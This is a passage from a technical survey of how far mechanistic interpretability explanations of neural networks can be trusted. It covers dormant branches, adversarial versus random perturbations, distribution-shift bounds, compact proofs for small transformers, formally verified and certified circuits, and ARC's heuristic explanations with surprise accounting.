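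The two-dimensional network classified only 59% of ordinary images correctly, so it was not a typical classifier. But a network with no narrow layer also reached a correlation of 0.79 after training with a strong penalty on large weights, which reduced its effective number of dimensions to eight. The causal evidence for the superposition route comes from small models trained on artificial data. The results on image classifiers are consistent with that route, but don't show how much of the classifiers' vulnerability it accounts for.

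### A branch that never acts on typical inputs

Interference is present on ordinary inputs, so a researcher can at least measure it there. A dormant branch leaves no such trace. Consider a network that computes

$$g(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - 6)$$
$$y(x) = f(x) + 100\,g(x)$$

Suppose that *u* is a fixed direction of length 1 and that *u* · *x* follows a standard normal distribution under *D*. Then *u* · *x* exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. When it is 6 or less, *g* is zero and the explanation "the network computes *f*" has no error. But on an input with *u* · *x* = 7, the network's output differs from *f*(*x*) by 100.

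Interventions on typical inputs do not reveal the branch either. Ablating it replaces zero with zero, and so does copying its value from one typical input to another. An experimenter could run millions of interchange interventions and get an IIA of 100%. Even a search that follows the slope of the output may fail, because the branch adds nothing to the slope while *g* is zero. In the example with 10,000 terms, each term contributes a little, so the slope gives the direction in which to change it. The dormant branch is easy to find here by reading the weights, but this is much harder when its activation condition depends on many earlier layers.

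This example is constructed. The closest thing in the work on superposition is the negative bias that, as Gorton and Lewis explain, networks can learn in order to suppress small amounts of interference. A unit with such a bias stays inactive until the interference outweighs the bias, then activates even though its own feature is absent. The unit also responds to that feature on ordinary inputs, so it isn't fully dormant. Neither their experiments nor those of Stevinson and colleagues isolate a branch in a trained network that is inactive on all typical inputs.

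### Large random noise and small chosen changes

The difference between random and coordinated change also applies to whole classifiers. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues proved in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) that a classifier can be accurate and withstand large random noise, yet misclassify almost every input after a small, deliberately chosen change.

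In their basic model, each input is a point in *n* dimensions. The two classes come from balls of radius 1 with centres 2*h* apart, and the classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. The points need not be uniform within a ball, but their density can nowhere exceed *A* times the uniform density. Under these assumptions:

- The share of points that the classifier gets wrong is at most ½*A*(1 − *h*²)^(*n*/2).
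- The share of points that no change of length *s* can push into the wrong class is at most ½*A*(1 − (*s* − *h*)²)^(*n*/2), for *s* between *h* and 1 + *h*.
- The probability that a random point ends up in the wrong class after a random change of length up to *s* is at most *A*(1 − (*h*/(1 + *s*))²)^(*n*/2), for *s* greater than *h*.

With *n* = 10,000, *A* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, the first bound is below 1 in 10²¹, so the classifier is practically never wrong. The second bound has the same value for *s* = 0.2, so a chosen change of that length causes an error on practically every point. By the third bound, a random change up to five times as long (length 1) causes an error less than 4 times in a million.

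In 10,000 dimensions, a random change of length 1 typically moves a point only about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 in any particular direction, including the direction of the boundary. A change of the same length chosen to point toward the boundary moves it the full distance of 1 in that direction. The points themselves also vary by only about 0.01 in that direction, so nearly all of them lie about 0.1 from the boundary.

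The result depends on the gap of *h* between the centres and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also studied two half-balls whose flat faces touch, so that many points lie extremely close to the boundary. Random changes then cause errors at a rate that stays above zero however large *n* becomes, and ordinary noise testing would reveal the weakness. The result also depends on the length of the change. Noise that alters every pixel by a fixed amount has a total length that grows with √*n*, so the third bound need not shrink. A more general version of the result allows any data distribution and a moderately curved boundary, but its bounds depend on how far the boundary deviates from a plane and how the data are distributed around it.

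Trained image classifiers show the same contrast. Sutton and colleagues trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median case, a network classified 95.8% of the test images correctly, and chosen changes could fool it on 90%. They also tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, up to five times as long as the chosen one. For 97% of these images, none of the random changes worked. When the random changes were up to ten times as long, at least one worked on 41% of the images. For ResNet50, a larger network that classifies images with about 50 times as many values, at least one worked on only 2.5%. This fits the predicted effect of dimension, although the networks and the number of classes also differed.

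These results are about a classifier's answers. Whether an explanation of the classifier also fails on the attacked inputs depends on how it is worded. In the two-ball model, "the classifier outputs which side of the boundary the point is on" stays true for every attacked input, but "the classifier outputs which ball the point came from" is true for almost all random inputs and false for the attacked ones. The experiments did not test circuits, though researchers have also seen published circuits fail on chosen inputs.

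Failures can lie close to typical inputs even without a flat boundary. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, considered inputs with *n* independent coordinates and any set of failures, of whatever shape, with probability at least ε. All but a share ρ of inputs then lie within a certain number of coordinate changes of a failure, and that number is at most proportional to

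$$\sqrt{n \,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon\rho}}$$

As *n* grows with ε and ρ fixed, this becomes a vanishing share of the coordinates. They also give an algorithm that finds the nearby failure by testing whether particular inputs fail. Its running time grows as a power of *n*/(ερ), so the search is feasible for moderately rare failures but may not be for a branch that activates once in a billion draws. Real pixels and words are far from independent. A nearby input in this sense may also look quite different to a person, because each changed coordinate can take any value.

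### When the distribution changes

Failures that are rare under *D* stay fairly rare if the distribution changes only moderately. Let *F* be the set of inputs on which the explanation fails, with probability ε under *D*. Suppose a new distribution *D*′ makes no input more than *B* times likelier than *D* does. Adding up the probabilities of the failing inputs gives

$$D'(F) = \sum_{x \in F} D'(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x \in F} B\,D(x) \;=\; B\,\varepsilon$$

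For continuous inputs the same argument works with densities and an integral.

With ε = 0.0001 and *B* = 100, the new failure rate is at most 1%. Even without knowing which inputs fail, a firm could therefore deploy a system to users who send some kinds of request up to 100 times as often as they occur in *D*, and the explanation would still hold for at least 99% of their inputs. The earlier limit of ε/α for a kind of input that makes up a share α of *D* is the case *B* = 1/α, because restricting *D* to that kind makes each of its inputs 1/α times as likely.

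This bound never rules out failure on a chosen input. Choosing a failing input *x*\* amounts to using a distribution that gives it probability 1, so *B* must be at least 1/*D*(*x*\*). Since *x*\* belongs to *F*, its probability under *D* is at most ε, so *B* is at least 1/ε. The bound *B*ε is therefore at least 1, which places no restriction on a probability. With ε = 0.0001, *B* is at least 10,000. If *x*\* has probability zero under *D*, no finite *B* is large enough.

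A theorem by Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, shows how quickly an explanation can fail when the new distribution favours its errors. It compares a correct model with a predictor built from an explanation. Their average losses under *D* differ by at most η, but in some region *A* the predictor's loss is higher by an average of at least γ. The shifted distribution draws from *D* with probability 1 − λ, and from the part of *D* inside *A* with probability λ:

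$$\tilde{D} = (1-\lambda)\,D + \lambda\,D(\cdot \mid A)$$

The first part contributes at least −(1 − λ)η to the predictor's excess loss and the second contributes at least λγ, so the excess loss is at least λγ − η. This bound is 0.04 when η = 0.01, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. No event's probability changes by more than λ, so Li regards the shift as modest. The correct model's average loss changes by at most λ times the largest possible loss.

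Li applied this to predictions from tabular data, such as which customers will leave a company, not to circuits. The argument carries over if the network replaces the correct model and disagreement with the network replaces loss. The network's disagreement with itself is zero, so η drops out of the bound. If *A* is the set of failures, the failure rate after the shift is at least λ. When λ is 0.1, an explanation that fails on 0.01% of inputs under *D* fails on about 10% after the shift.

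The new failure rate exactly equals the reweighting bound. The shift makes each input in *A* (1 − λ) + λ/*D*(*A*) = 0.9 + 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000.9 times as likely, and multiplying this by ε gives 10.009%. The bound therefore cannot be improved without further assumptions.

Li concludes that no single explanation that simplifies a model can remain faithful under every distribution. But the theorem assumes that the region *A* exists. Li expects it to exist because, on Li's account, any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. This isn't always true. An explanation that omits a component whose output weights are all zero is simpler than the network but matches it on every input.

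Whether a shift counts as small depends on how it arises. If the same kinds of users change how often they ask about various subjects, it may be realistic to assume a limit on how much likelier any input becomes, which keeps the failure rate below *B*ε. If an attacker supplies a tenth of a system's inputs, no event's probability has to change by more than 0.1, but every one of the attacker's inputs can be a failure.

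## What has been proved about mechanisms, and at what cost

A proof has to cover every input in the stated set, so it can't miss a rare failure the way random sampling or a search can. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which is feasible only for very small sets. Researchers who know the mechanism may be able to write a shorter proof, in which one argument covers many inputs at once.

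### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a tiny transformer with one attention head and no multilayer perceptron. The model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and average accuracy was 99.92% over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

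The head attends from the last position to all four numbers but gives larger ones much more weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so for the sequence 23, 50, 7, 31, nearly all the attention goes to 50. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, have little effect.

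Each theorem gives a lower bound *b* on an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\text{score}(M(x))\big] \;\ge\; b$$

The score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average is the network's accuracy. Under *D*, every sequence is equally likely. A proof consists of a program and a human-written argument that the program never returns more than the true accuracy of any network with this design. Running the program on a particular network's weights gives *b*. These proofs are computer-assisted, but no proof checker has verified them from end to end. Gross and colleagues also left a small gap, because their argument assumes exact real arithmetic, but the program rounds.

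### From every sequence to pairs of numbers

They wrote 102 versions of the program, which use different amounts of knowledge about the mechanism. The main versions compare as follows, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
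| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention scores and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For the sequence 23, 50, 7, 31, it checks sequences such as 23, 50, 23, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so a mixture of 23s and 7s can't distort the output more than the worse of the two alone. If the network gets all the related simple sequences right, it must get the original right too. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The program also saves computation by assuming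 the least favourable order of the numbers, which is one reason it can't guarantee the full 99.92%.

A sub-cubic proof can't go through every combination of three numbers. It relies on the head giving little weight to most numbers well below the largest. For each pair of largest and last number, it groups all sufficiently small third numbers together and assumes the worst case among them. The program counts a sequence as a failure if it contains a number too close to the largest.

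The proof also has to add effects it has bounded separately, which can make the total bound much looser. Suppose one part of the network contributes *k* to the right answer's lead and another contributes −*k*, where *k* depends on the input and ranges from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0 − 10 = −10. The averaging trick moves the predictable part of one contribution into the other before taking minimums, so that the two cancel. In the sub-cubic proof, this roughly doubles the guarantee, from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation.

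The proofs save much more computation on longer sequences. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. They could only estimate the true accuracy by sampling, which gave about 99.5%.

### An average over inputs, a worst case for the rest

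When a proof takes a shortcut, it skips a calculation and has to allow for any result that calculation could have had. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts of the network to their most harmful values. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the outputs of heads outside the IOI circuit with their averages, which tested how well the circuit did with typical values in those places. Some other combination of values could still make the circuit fail, so this test can't support a guarantee.

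The theorem is still about an average over inputs. For each group of sequences, the program checks whether the network would be right even if the unexplained parts took their worst values. If so, it counts the whole group as correct, and otherwise as wrong. The bound *b* is the share of sequences in the groups that pass. A bound of 95.3% means this proof can't show that the network is right on the other 4.7%, though the network does get nearly all of those right.

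The guarantee is worst-case within the groups that pass, since the network gets every sequence in them right, so the theorem is easy to adapt to another distribution. If users draw 99% of their sequences from groups that passed, accuracy is at least 99%, however they choose within those groups. If an attacker picks a sequence from a group that didn't pass, the theorem guarantees nothing, although the network will probably still be right.

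The theorem bounds the network's accuracy, not the failure rate of an explanation. Brute force proves the same kind of statement without any mechanism, so the evidence for the mechanism is that a program based on it gets a high bound from few operations. A program based on a wrong mechanism would still return a valid bound, but probably a low one. Gross and colleagues found some support for this by comparing networks under the same kind of proof. When the proof treated the attention scores as one simple pattern, the bounds tended to be higher for networks whose scores were closer to that pattern.

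### How small errors pile up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. One pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, accounts for almost everything in the product and is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. A short proof can compute the effect of the strongest patterns exactly, but it must also bound the effect of the rest, preferably without doing the computationally intensive multiplications.

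In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the remainder changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder is practically harmless. Proof methods differ in how much of this they can establish.

| How the proof limits the remainder | Limit on its effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 |
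| Multiply three, then assume the worst for the fourth | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest stretch of each matrix | 43 |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

The "stretch" here is a matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can lengthen any vector. Multiplying four of these values covers the worst case, in which each matrix lengthens a vector as much as it can and outputs it in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. In the trained network these directions don't line up, but there is no obvious short proof of that. With a limit of 43, the remainder could outweigh the difference between numbers up to six apart. With a limit of 2,732, it could outweigh even the difference between 0 and 63, which is about 440, so that limit is too large to prove anything.

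The arithmetic is similar to that of the 10,000 small disturbances, where the worst case was 100 times the typical size, but here the gap grows with every matrix in the chain. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge for the approach, and suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

### Proofs that find gaps in explanations

Later work extends the approach to networks with perceptrons. Researchers had often studied networks that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, but had either left the perceptron unexplained or listed its output for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) argues that such a list is no shorter than what it describes. It proposes instead that the perceptron approximates an integral by adding up the outputs of many neurons. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards a unified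 and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that this insight makes it possible to bound the network's error in linear time.

Wu and colleagues studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of these networks. According to one, the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them. According to the other, each neuron responds to certain families of rearrangements, called cosets.

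Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. The weights of each neuron come from a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement only reorders the vectors within that set. When the neurons' outputs are combined, the score of each candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the right one, so the right answer outscores the runner-up by the same margin on every input.

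Their proof has three steps:

1. Build an idealised network for which the explanation is exactly true.
2. Run it once to find the margin, which is the same for all 14,400 inputs.
3. For each input, bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.

Wherever the margin is larger than this distance, the real network must give the right answer. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force.

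Of the 100 networks Wu and colleagues trained, 45 got a guarantee of at least 95%, and about half got 0%. They inspected the failures and found that many did not fit the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same across a group of neurons varied, and in others, some required neurons were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The proof based on cosets gave a guarantee of 0% for all 100 networks.

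The researchers who proposed the coset explanation had tested it with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction as before, which limits how much such interventions can show. A tight bound would have been much stronger support. A bound of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation than a tight bound is for it, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The coset explanation does describe real properties of the neurons, despite its bounds.

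Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, assess four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, including accuracy and simplicity. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these criteria into account. Jaburi also worked on the proofs for rearrangements.

### Circuits that match the network throughout a region

The inputs so far came from finite lists, whereas an image classifier takes continuous ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit stays close to the full network at every point of a continuous region. Their condition on inputs is

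$$\big\| f_C(z \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f(z) \big\| \;\le\; \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

Here *f* is the full network, *f_C* is the circuit, and α is a fixed set of values for everything outside the circuit. *Z* consists of every image within a certain small distance of a sample image. The failure rate ε is zero for any distribution over *Z*.

To prove this, they use a neural network verifier called α,β-CROWN. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of an unacceptable output, and determines whether any input in the set can produce such an output. α,β-CROWN calculates bounds on the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. If the bounds exclude the unacceptable outputs, the property holds for every input in the region.

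Verifiers normally examine one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network that feeds the same image to both. The verifier then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. Checking each output separately would be much less informative. If each were known only to lie between 2 and 5, one could not rule out a gap as large as 3, even if the two outputs were always nearly equal.

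A second condition concerns the ablation values. The image stays fixed while the activations outside the circuit take any values that they could have on some input in the region:

$$\big\| f_C(x_j \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f(x_j) \big\| \;\le\; \delta \quad \text{for every reachable } \alpha \text{ and every sample } x_j$$

To check this, the joined network takes two images. The circuit processes one, and the full network processes the other to supply the activations outside the circuit. This avoids having to choose zero, an average or some other replacement for those activations, but the test is demanding because the circuit must work with every set of activations supplied this way.

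A useful circuit should be small as well as match the network, since the whole network always matches itself. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal". In their toy example, six components output *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁⊕*x*₂, *x*₁⊕*x*₂ and 0, where ⊕ is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines these outputs with ⊕, which always gives *x*₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
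|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | Components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Component 1 |

A simple way to find a small circuit is to start with the whole network and try removing components one at a time, keeping each removal that passes verification. This gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. That isn't always true, because an added component can disturb the result. Hadad and colleagues prove that it is true provided that the circuit must meet both conditions, that the ablation values come from a region at least as large as the input region, and that any mixture of reachable activations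 is itself reachable.

One way to look for the smallest valid circuit is to identify groups of components from which every valid circuit must include at least one. These groups give a lower limit on the circuit's size. Some of the circuits found by removing components one at a time were exactly at this limit, so no smaller valid circuit exists in those cases.

They tested the method on small networks for four image sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked only sampled images, then tested whether the resulting circuits met the input condition throughout the region.

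| Image set | Components (sampled / proved) | Sampled circuits that met the condition | Time (sampled / proved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s / 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s / 10 min |
| GTSRB | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s / 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 3 min |

All the proved circuits met the condition, usually with only a few more components. Results for the ablation condition were similar. Circuits found with zeros or averages met that condition 33% to 63% of the time. Proving it took from about 3 minutes for TaxiNet to 90 minutes for CIFAR-10.

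These are worst-case claims, but they cover very small parts of the input space. Gross and colleagues' theorem covers an unexamined sequence if it falls in a group that passed. Hadad and colleagues' theorem almost certainly won't apply to a new photograph of a truck, because the photograph would have to lie in a region around one of the sample images. Their proof identifies which filters are enough to reproduce the output, but not what those filters compute.

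### Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

The circuit that researchers find also depends on the examples they use to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a discovery method which guarantees that any component it certifies as part of the circuit will stay in the circuit if researchers add, remove or replace up to *r* examples.

The method works with any algorithm that turns a set of examples into a circuit. It makes 1,000 random subsets of the examples, leaving out each example with probability *p*, and runs the algorithm on every subset. A component that appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits is certified as in, and one that is absent from more than τ is certified as out. The method abstains on the others and leaves them out of the final circuit. The number of edits it can tolerate is

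$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The formula holds because a random subset leaves out all *r* edited examples with probability *pʳ*, and the edits then make no difference. They can therefore change a component's share by at most 1 − *pʳ*. For images, Anani and colleagues normally used *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. With these values, one edit can lower a share of 95% to no less than 55%, which is still a majority, but two edits could lower it to 31%, so *r* is 1. A single edit therefore can't switch a verdict from "in" to "out", but it could lower the share below 95% and turn the verdict into an abstention. The method estimates the shares from samples, so the guarantee has 99.9% confidence rather than certainty. With larger example sets, the method could tolerate up to 59 edits.

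The certified circuits also did better on unfamiliar data. Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 classes of photographs in the classifier ResNet-101, switched off everything outside each circuit, and measured how often the circuit recognised images of its class. For each method, they report the circuit size with the highest accuracy.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
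|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (same kind as the examples) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV (shifted) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (shifted) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits used 34% of the components, compared with 70% for the ordinary ones. In GPT-2 Small, both kinds of circuit solved the IOI task perfectly on familiar prompts, but the certified circuit used 13% of the connections, while the ordinary one used 30%. On shifted prompts, the certified circuit used 49% of the connections, compared with 80% for the ordinary one, and was slightly more accurate.

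The photograph results don't show that the circuits explain the network. On ImageNet-A, the full network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the two usually give different answers. Each circuit is also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The scores do show that removing unstable components leaves those that favour the class. Anani and colleagues found that the removed components often responded to things that merely accompany the class, such as hands and wrists for digital watches.

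None of these improvements is part of the theorem, which does not cover the network's behaviour. A discovery algorithm that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every set of examples would pass the stability test. Hadad and colleagues prove that a fixed circuit matches the network as the input varies, whereas Anani and colleagues prove that the circuit stays the same as the examples vary. The guarantee from Anani and colleagues takes much less computation, about 2.4 times as much as running the discovery algorithm once, so it works for networks far too large for current verifiers.

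### The objection that proof is too strict

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the project's paper, argues that a proof must bound every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those incidental to the behaviour. If a neuron that detects curves feeds a later curve detector, the connection between them seems to explain why the later neuron responds to curves. A proof would also have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the signal, whereas researchers normally assume there is no such neuron until someone finds one.

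ARC adds that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. If the digits of π behave like random ones, a tenth of them are zeros, but ARC regarded a proof of this as out of reach. Similarly, what remains of the number-comparing network's matrices after removing the main patterns looks like noise. This is a good reason to expect that the errors won't line up, but a proof can't assume it. ARC would rather assume there is no further structure until someone points it out, and estimate the errors instead of bounding them.

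The sub-cubic proofs support this objection, since their bounds are far below the true accuracy even though the mechanism is essentially right. The zeros in Wu and colleagues' results partly counter it, because many of them came from real gaps in the explanation. A low bound alone isn't enough to tell whether the bound is loose or the explanation has gaps. The behavioural proofs here also cover only small image classifiers and networks with a single layer or hidden layer, and none covers a language model even as large as GPT-2 Small.

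Only a proof can guarantee that no input in the covered set will fail, including one that an attacker has searched for. Interventions on typical inputs could not reveal the dormant branch in the earlier example, which was active only when *u* · *x* exceeded 6. A proof that the network computes *f* must show that the branch is zero throughout the stated set. This is easy if *u* · *x* is at most 6 for every input in the set. If the set contains even one input with *u* · *x* = 7, no valid proof exists, and an exact verifier would return that input or another like it as a counterexample.

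## Estimating typical behaviour from a network's structure

Even where no proof exists, someone who has read the weights can calculate how often the dormant branch acts without running the network. Using the formula for the normal distribution, they would get about once in a billion inputs. A mechanistic estimate like this one derives average behaviour from a network's weights and structure instead of from sampled inputs. It supports only a typical-case claim, since an attacker who knows *u* can activate the branch every time.

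### Unrelated until someone finds a connection

ARC's alternative to a proof is a "heuristic explanation", an estimate that treats the parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. The estimate changes if someone later points out more structure, whereas a correct proof stays correct. Confidence in a heuristic explanation therefore depends on how thoroughly people have looked for structure it omits.

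ARC tested a heuristic explanation on the network that outputs the largest of four numbers, for which Gross and colleagues had proved lower bounds on accuracy. The explanation roughly follows their cubic proof, but approximates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the lower bounds from the shorter proofs.

### Counting surprise in bits

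A heuristic explanation can give nearly the right answer by luck, or because its author tuned it until it did. ARC's test for this is surprise accounting. An event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin that lands the way someone called it carries one bit. The total for an explanation is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise of the behaviour given the explanation}$$

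The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could easily have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who has the explanation. These terms play the same roles as the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both terms are in bits, so they can be added.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its upper and lower halves are each a tree of seven AND and OR gates over the same eight inputs, and a final gate joins them. The gates look randomly arranged, but the output is always TRUE.

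| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, an output of TRUE on each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits. A brute-force proof would also have to check 256 cases.

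An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Specifying that the last gate is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit, and it lowers the surprise of each TRUE from 1 bit to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415. The total surprise over 256 inputs is then 106.25 bits. This explanation isn't a proof, since it gives TRUE a probability of only 75%.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other half has none, while in later layers both halves have NOT gates in the same positions. Checking this takes 1 bit for each of the 15 pairs of positions. The pattern makes each wire in the upper half tend to carry the opposite value to its counterpart in the lower half. If no pattern in the AND and OR gates is taken into account, the correlation is −1 in the first layer and roughly halves with each later layer. It is −0.125 at the last gate,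 which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The 15 extra bits are offset by a reduction of 15.08, so the total hardly changes.

The last pattern is that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other, for another 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the lower half computes the exact opposite of the upper half. One of them is therefore always TRUE, and nothing surprising remains. The explanation is now also a proof, which ARC doesn't require. For a circuit that scrambles its input like a cryptographic hash function, the best explanation would probably treat the output as random.

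ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour to judge whether a shorter explanation might exist. Here ARC had chosen the upper half at random and copied its negation into the lower half, so there was no further structure to find. By the same standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised a set of facts if no other explanation of its behaviour has a lower total.

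### A hundred inputs that all return 1

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) contrasts deduction with sampling in an extreme case. A network takes *n* bits and returns a number. A crude heuristic explanation suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Anyone who treated these inputs as a sample would put the average at 1. ARC's estimator has to return

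$$\frac{100}{2^n}$$

With *n* = 20 that is 100 out of 1,048,576, or about 0.0001.

If the network returns 1 on every input, this answer is badly wrong. But the estimator has 100 outputs and no structural evidence that the other inputs give the same result. A sampling method infers this by induction, because randomly drawn inputs usually resemble the rest. ARC believes that if a network always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why, and it allows the estimator to return 1 only after receiving that explanation.

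Deduction has an advantage over sampling when the event is rare. Suppose that a detector flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector makes the conditions independent, the probability of a flag is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by waiting for flags would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating each condition separately takes about 3 million in all. The risk is that the conditions are not independent. If they always occurred together for some reason that nobody had noticed, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

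### The matching sampling principle

Some networks have little structure to exploit. Suppose a network takes 100 bits but its output depends only on the first 10, and it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. An explanation can identify the bits that matter, but nothing explains the 49%, which is just how the weights happened to come out, so the estimator has to try the combinations. If it has time for only 512, it tries those and assumes that half of the rest give 1, which is only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore conjectures that deduction can always at least match sampling for the same amount of computation. It expects deduction to do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

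To state this precisely, let *M*_θ(*c*, *x*) be the output of a network with weights θ, where *c* specifies a question and *x* is a random input. The matching sampling principle holds that every network design has an estimator *G*, and every θ has an explanation *a* whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every target error ε

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\big(G(\theta, a, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_{x}[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{x}[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

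In this section, ε is the size of an error, not a failure rate. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs, and *G* may take at most a constant multiple of the time those runs would need. For ε = 0.01, the comparison is with 10,000 runs. *G* must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this term, but as a rough test it asks whether the method avoids random sampling.

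An earlier version of the principle had no *c* and covered only the network's average output. The explanation could then just be that average, and *G* could copy it. Adding *c* prevents this, because a short explanation cannot list the answers to an enormous number of possible questions.

The questions have to be random as well as numerous. Among so many, a few will by chance have answers far from what the network's structure would lead us to expect. An adversary who could choose *c* would choose one of those, and no explanation of reasonable length could cover them all. The principle is therefore a claim about typical questions as well as typical inputs, and it does not apply to questions chosen to defeat the estimator.

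The principle is also only a claim that an explanation exists. In ARC's second version, an algorithm follows the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes, in time at most proportional to the training time. If this doubled the cost of producing a model, ARC would consider the extra expense small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

### Passing a distribution through a random network

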